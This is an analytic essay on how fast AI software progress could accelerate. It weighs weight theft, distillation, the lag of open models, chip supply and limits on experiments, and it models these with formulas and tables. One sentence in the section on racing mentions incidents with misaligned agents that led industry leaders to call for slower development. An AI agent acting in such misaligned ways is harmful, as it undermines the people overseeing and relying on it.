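The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make its own models cheaper to run, but a rival can also distill a model without access to its weights.

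For those who obtain a leaked, stolen or copied model, the most serious shortage is usually chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to remote employees, and a country can employ only as many as its chips can run. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, stolen weights would give the thief better researchers but no additional compute for experiments.

The thief would also find it hard to build the next version, because they couldn't learn from the weights alone how the developer made them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers that kind of knowledge, which is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. A thief who got both the weights and this knowledge would fall behind more slowly than one who got only the weights.

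### How secure the weights are

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research institute RAND. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
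| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, cites the study for the view that leading companies are not on track to keep out state attackers and would probably need help. Parrack argues that the American lead is an illusion if China can take it overnight.

Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress that China used to have little reason to steal AI, but that this is changing. The best models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China could not try it. Withholding a model makes it harder to distil but increases the incentive to steal it. That incentive would be strongest during takeoff, when a company might keep its best models for AI research entirely to itself.

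The *AI 2027* scenario forecast such a theft for February 2027. In the story, China steals the weights of a model that is already speeding up the leading American company's research, and the US government responds by tightening the company's security. By the autumn, China is about two months behind. People who want the company to keep going use this as an argument against slowing down. They win in one of the scenario's two endings and lose in the other. This is a forecast of how people might react, so it is not evidence that a theft would speed up the leader.

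### How much distillation helps

Much more evidence exists about distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

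In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic made a larger accusation. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Euronext.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much computation such data saves. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The savings range from several-fold on tests of difficult science questions to more than a hundredfold on mathematics tests. Epoch's weak guess is that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computation several-fold but doesn't close it. A fourfold saving would equal about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

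The follower gains those seven months, but the frontier does not advance. Distillation is also slow compared with a fast takeoff. Epoch supposes that a follower needs three months for a new training run even if it instantly understands the leader's methods. In the earlier example, the leader's software doubles ten times in about three months.

Analysts disagree about how much distillation has contributed to real models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 with distilled data and with banned American chips in Thailand. He adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, distillation contributed relatively little, and Moonshot did well at scaling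 up data, algorithms and training environments.

If Moonshot's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it had about 26 billion tokens by February, six times what the R1 experiments used. That is enough to help, but it doesn't show how much distillation did help, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that benchmark scores can't distinguish gains due to distillation from gains due to good engineering.

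### How far behind open models are

The lag between open and closed models shows how quickly frontier abilities become available to everyone, by any route. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The August estimate comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

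| Published | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The later, larger figures measure narrower skills, so they don't show that open models are falling further behind. K3 may even have been closer than usual in general ability. SCSP puts it 5 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on Epoch's capability index, while Epoch AI puts the average gap in the first months of 2026 at 8 points.

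All these comparisons start from the day a closed model becomes available or appears in tests. Companies use their best models internally before that, so the lag behind the real frontier is longer. The lag could grow a lot during takeoff. If the leader is progressing at six times the recent pace, a follower four months behind is missing two years' worth of progress at the recent pace.

The lag could also be steady even if copying had no effect on takeoff. If followers always match the leader's models four months later and the leader ignores them, the frontier advances as it would have without them.

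### What a thief's chips could add

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images, chip sales and public documents to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much capacity.

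Epoch AI's records show that the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about as much computing power as Horinger. At the 2026 rate of about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, chipmakers sell roughly that much computing power every day.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028. If the computing capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, the site will then have less than 3% of that capacity.

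A thief with only the chips at Horinger could still run a large research group of AI copies. At Davidson's 2023 figure of 10^16 operations a second for each human-level copy, the chips could run about 16,000 copies day and night at their peak rate. More efficient models would allow many more copies, but the same chips would also have to run the group's experiments.

Suppose the leader has 7 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI may by the end of 2026, and uses half of them for research, while the thief has the same model and uses all of Horinger for research. The leader has 43 times as much computing power for research as the thief, so with Davidson and Houlden's medians its software improves almost ten times as fast (43^0.6). The leader's software doubles ten times in 98 days, which is less than the 109 days the thief needs for its first doubling.

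A large Chinese developer would have more than one data centre, but probably less computation than its American rival. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computation as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's exponents give a figure of 2.1. At that rate, a thief who caught up on the first day would have completed about four doublings when the leader completed its tenth. A single theft closes the gap for a few weeks, so the thief would have to keep stealing to keep up.

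None of this speeds up the leader unless the leader learns of the thief's discoveries. The table shows the largest possible effect, assuming that every discovery reaches the leader immediately and none repeats work the leader has already done. The last row is for comparison.

| Chips added to the leader's research | Research computation | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.2 months |
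| Horinger | 1.02 times | About a day less |
| A Chinese developer's research chips | 1.3 times | 2.8 months |
| Every AI chip in China | 2.4 times | 1.9 months |
| The leader's own serving chips | 2 times | 2.1 months |

The figure for all of China assumes about 5 million H100-equivalents, which may be too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

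Real gains would be smaller in every row that involves another group, because separate groups duplicate work. MiniMax and Z.ai can copy published ideas, but most of their research computation still goes into experiments, some of which presumably repeat what American companies already know. A thief would also be using copies of the leader's AI researchers, which would tend to have the same ideas. American companies do learn of some findings, because Chinese developers publish a lot and American companies read their papers.

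A theft could matter more than the table suggests if a state pooled its chips and became the new leader. If China put all 5 million of its H100-equivalents into research with a stolen model, it would have more research computation than the American company in the example and would finish the ten doublings in about 2.6 months. Parrack treats this as a serious objection to relying on America's larger total, since that total is divided between companies. But the American company could regain the advantage by moving its own serving chips to research.

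The other possibility is that progress needs little computation. Horinger could run about 650 experiments a day of the size that agents had in InnovationEval, and each would be large enough to train the brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines. If progress depends on a missing idea, a second group looking in different places could find it first. In that case, an open release or a leak would help more than a theft by one state because it would reach thousands of groups, though most of the chips outside the largest developers are already in use for other work.

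AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its sanctions as weakly as it does now, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. If China stole a model, it would therefore have much more to contribute to a takeoff in 2033 than to one in 2027.

### Whether the leader races or slows down

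Moving the leader's own serving chips to research shortens the time the ten doublings take by about a month, compared with a day for Horinger. So the largest effect of a theft could come from the leader's response. A company that learned of a theft might also shorten its safety tests or start using new models internally sooner.

But leading American companies already compete closely with one another, so a foreign rival may add little pressure to race. Racing also hasn't been their only response to close followers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes American companies scrambling to respond to K3. Two months after K3's release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development of frontier AI, following a series of incidents with misaligned agents. Those were only calls, and a confirmed theft by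 a state might provoke a different reaction than a cheaper competing product would.

The threat of theft is also a reason to slow down. Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to secure their weights, and that they have enough of a lead in chips to do so. Even a short delay would outweigh most of the gains in the table. If the leader stopped research for two weeks to improve its security, it would lose as much time as it could gain from a Chinese developer that shared every discovery. Stricter security could also slow research permanently, by limiting access to information and the places where models can run. A permanent slowdown of 10% would add about 11 days to the ten doublings.

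Copying could also reduce the money available for frontier models. McGuire warns that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on training if rivals can copy the results for free. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If lost sales cut the yearly growth of a leading company's computation from fourfold to twofold, the company would have half as much after a year as it otherwise would, a loss of 3.6 months at the recent rate.

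So far there is little sign that open models are reducing AI developers' revenue or investment. AI investment reached about $1 trillion in 2026 while open models stayed a few months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, even though they thought K3 and its closest open rival could do many of the same coding tasks. Customers who switch to open models also still need chips. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire notes that almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American firms. Some of the money that AI developers lose would therefore go to chipmakers and cloud companies, which could spend it on more computation. The supply of hardware would keep growing, but developers would have less to spend on the experiments and training runs that produce better frontier models.

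## Whether limited experiments cancel the gains, and how the factors combine

The most common objection to a fast software takeoff is that researchers need chips to train models and find out whether their ideas work. Once a company has more good ideas than it can test, extra researchers or extra skill soon stop helping. Ideas also get harder to find, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down however clever the AI became. This objection applies to several of the factors that could speed up takeoff. For example, a thief who steals a model gains AI researchers but no chips to test their ideas.

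### The limit as a formula

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies use σ% more computation per researcher. When σ is above 1, computation and researchers are substitutes, and a company short of one can use more of the other instead. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a company needs both.

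The usual formula is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, it is

R = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the research input, and L and C are multiples of today's labour and experiment compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^0.5 × C^0.5, the version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where enough labour can always make up for missing experiments. If ρ is negative, extra labour can raise research input only up to a ceiling. With ρ at −0.5 and C at 1, unlimited labour reduces the first term to zero, leaving (½)^(−2), so research input can rise at most 4-fold. The pace of software progress is R^λ, so with λ at 0.6 it can rise at most 2.3-fold. With ρ at −0.2, the ceilings are 32-fold for research input and 8-fold for the pace of progress.

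The table also shows what happens to the ten doublings of software after full research automation. The calculation starts with 900 times today's labour (30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast), holds computation fixed, and uses Davidson and Houlden's medians for everything else.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace | Pace at the start | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
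| 0 | 1 | No limit | 7.7 times | 3.4 months |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 64 times | 5.5 times | 7 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8 times | 4.0 times | 13 months |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 32 months |

(The first row gives 3.4 months instead of the usual 3.2 because the formula starts at 7.7 times the old pace instead of 8.)

Ten doublings would have taken thirty months on the past trend, so with ρ at −0.5, progress under full automation is no faster than that trend. However, the past trend relied on a growing supply of chips.

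Even a mild limit matters, because r is close to 1. Every doubling of software makes the next improvement about 19% harder to find. If ρ is 0, the doubling also provides enough extra AI labour to raise the pace of research by 23%, so progress accelerates slightly. If ρ is −0.2, that labour raises the pace by only 8% at first, so progress slows from the start.

### Why the estimates disagree

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, and they argue that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion within one order of magnitude. They note that decades of better programming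 tools have not made science much faster, and concede that all this evidence is weak.

More recent evidence weakens the last argument. Cotra uses METR's assessment to infer that software at Anthropic is improving two to three times as fast as before, even though people still do part of the research. If ρ were −0.5, even unlimited AI labour could make software improve at most 2.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate is therefore evidence against a limit as tight as −0.5, but it isn't decisive, because Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing and METR's range for the acceleration starts at 1.1 times.

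Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They got two opposite answers:

| How they count experiments | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
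|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 2.58 | Labour easily replaces computation |
| Number of experiments as large as a frontier training run | −0.10, in effect zero | Labour can't replace experiments at all |

Both answers come from the same history of prices and spending. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But frontier training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so experiments of that size became more expensive. The growing share would then suggest that companies couldn't replace those experiments by hiring more researchers.

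I don't think the second estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how much computation went into research, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. It drops from above 1 to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated another way, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

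Later work has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computation. Even if σ is 1, labour would then have a weight of only a third. They calculate that this would reduce the returns to research to a third of their value with labour as the only input, which puts all of their central estimates below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, changing the weight of labour from a half to a third lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8.

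In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They avoid relying on σ by asking how much more research gets done for each point a model gains on Epoch's capability index. Progress sustains itself if each point increases research by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April after a gain of about 16 points, which works out to at most 9% per point. Staff have since reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. That further tripling would pass the threshold only if models gained fewer than about seven points in the meantime, and self-reported speed-ups are probably too high.

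The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. However, their answers couldn't distinguish a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.5, because doubling the researchers from today's balance raises the pace by 23% in the first case and 21% in the second. The managers would need to imagine a hundred times as many researchers, for which the formula gives 4.0 times today's pace if ρ is 0 and 2.0 times if ρ is −0.5.

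One existing survey question did use a larger change. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computation would make their progress 40% slower. With equal weights and ρ at 0, the formula predicts a loss of at least half, and a negative ρ predicts a larger one. If the researchers are right, experiments limit their progress less than any row of the first table implies. But they were considering a tenfold cut in computation, which is very different from a 900-fold increase in labour.

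### Getting more out of each experiment

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett that economists' estimates of ρ, which run from −1.2 to −0.15, mostly come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. Applying them to AI research means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in weeks.

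Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computation. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together, with C rising in step with S in the formula, and the ten doublings take 3.1 months with ρ at −0.2 and 5.7 months with ρ at −0.5, instead of 13 and 32. These times are too optimistic, because past software trends already include the benefit of experiments needing less computation. Still, whether experiments come to need less computation affects the result more than the exact value of ρ does.

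A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of frontier models matter, and that better algorithms leave the number of these experiments unchanged because frontier models also grow in effective compute. Davidson responds that companies may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress.

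The second response is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress appeared only because training runs kept growing, and they can't keep growing with a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments can also mislead, as with the optimisers that lost most of their advantage in larger models.

Skill can also make a limited supply of experiments more productive. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computation, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human experts. If that carried over to frontier research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many experiments. Research would speed up by 28% if ρ were 0, and by up to 65% if experiments were the only bottleneck. A tight limit on experiments therefore makes taste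 more valuable, even though it makes extra researchers nearly worthless.

Companies with abundant AI labour could also shift to research that needs fewer experiments, as Lifland expects, perhaps theory, scaffolding or better training data. This would change the weights in the formula. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the highest possible pace with ρ at −0.2 would be 37 times the old pace instead of 8 times. But companies presumably choose their present mix of research because it works best, so research that needs few chips may yield less.

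Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the limit would probably not matter until the late stages of an explosion. The first table suggests it could matter earlier, since at −0.2 the ten doublings already take four times as long. Overall, he was more cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. Some new models still omit the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves it to future research.

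### Which accelerants the limit affects

Using chips better, redirecting them from other work and making new ones all ease the limit on experiments, because a company can use the extra compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. The shortage of experiments still limits the gains from more copies, more efficient inference and stolen weights, which add only labour. The table shows how much the pace rises when a company that already has 900 times today's labour doubles its labour, its compute for experiments, or both.

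| ρ | Twice the AI researchers | Twice the experiment compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 52% |
| −0.2 | 8% | 39% | 52% |
| −0.5 | 1% | 49% | 52% |

Doubling all of a company's computation gives the same 52% whatever ρ is, but it saves more time when progress is slow. It shortens the ten doublings by about a month if ρ is 0, and by more than four months if ρ is −0.2.

Whether limited experiments cancel the gains from a factor could depend on its details. Faster kernels help get around the limit if they speed up training, because more experiments can then be run. If they only speed up text generation, they add AI researchers, who may still have too few experiments to work with. A new paradigm avoids the limit only if its advantage shows up in small models.

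Shared skills are the hardest factor to classify because their effect depends on what the parallel penalty applies to. If it applies to the whole research input, removing it raises the highest possible pace from 2.3 times to 4 times with ρ at −0.5, and from 8 times to 32 times with ρ at −0.2. If it applies only to researchers, removing it has the same effect as adding researchers.

### Combining two accelerants

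With ρ back at 0, the combined effect of two accelerants is easy to calculate. Suppose a company doubles all its computation on the first day, and copies of its AI share skills so well that the parallel penalty disappears. The last column adds a 30-day training run at the end to turn the new algorithms into a new model.

| | Ten doublings | Ten doublings and a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 3.2 months | 128 days |
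| Computation doubled | 2.1 months | 95 days |
| No parallel penalty | 1.0 month | 60 days |
| Both | 0.5 months | 45 days |

Doubling computation alone shortens takeoff by 1.1 months, and shared skills alone shorten it by 2.2. Adding the two gives a reduction of 3.3 months, which is impossible because the whole reference case is shorter than that. Multiplying the two speed-ups comes closer, but it gives a takeoff of about 0.65 months instead of 0.5, because doubling computation raises the pace by 52% when there is a parallel penalty and by 100% when there isn't.

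The training run changes the result more. The two accelerants together make research over six times as fast, but they make research and training combined less than three times as fast. Training takes 30 of the remaining 45 days, so even infinitely fast research couldn't bring the total below 30 days. Eth and Davidson treat training time and the fixed supply of experiment compute as the two main obstacles to a software explosion, and removing one makes the other more important.

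The company can shorten the run from 30 days to about a week by using two of the ten doublings for speed, but the new model is then less capable than it would otherwise be.

The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute use adds up. If both use the same amount at first and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. AI will probably make the fastest progress on parts that a computer can check, such as kernels, so a burst of progress could stall on the parts that a computer can't check.

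### Accelerants that come together

Forecasters often estimate each accelerant separately, but many accelerants depend on the same facts. For example, extra copies, cheaper inference and stolen weights will all help less than expected if experiments tightly limit progress, and will all help if the limit is loose. Suppose two accelerants each have a 20% chance of a large effect. The chance that both have one is 4% if they are independent, but 20% if they depend entirely on the same fact. Treating accelerants as independent therefore underestimates the chance of very fast takeoffs and of takeoffs in which none of them helps.

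The hardware accelerants instead have a common cause. One impressive demonstration could persuade investors to spend more, companies to move chips from customers to research, and governments to step in. But these efforts would all compete for the same chips. In the earlier example, moving OpenAI's serving chips to research doubled its research computation, and pooling the chips of all five large developers multiplied it by seven. The sevenfold increase already includes the doubling, so the combined gain is sevenfold rather than fourteenfold.

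Other factors that could speed up takeoff work against each other. For example, a company that moves chips from serving customers to research loses the revenue that would have paid for next year's chips.

A new paradigm could remove several limits on takeoff speed at once, an effect that estimating each factor separately would miss. If it comes late, developers may already have a large stock of spare chips. If it learns as efficiently as Byrnes expects, experiments would need little compute. It might also learn on the job, which would let copies share skills.

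A forecaster can account for all this by simulating complete histories instead of adding up the months from each factor. For each history, the forecaster would first set the shared conditions, such as how tightly experiments are limited and whether a new paradigm arrives. They would then choose values for the accelerants that fit those conditions, count each chip only once, and include the time that training runs take. Davidson and Houlden draw their main parameters independently, so their simulations don't yet do this.
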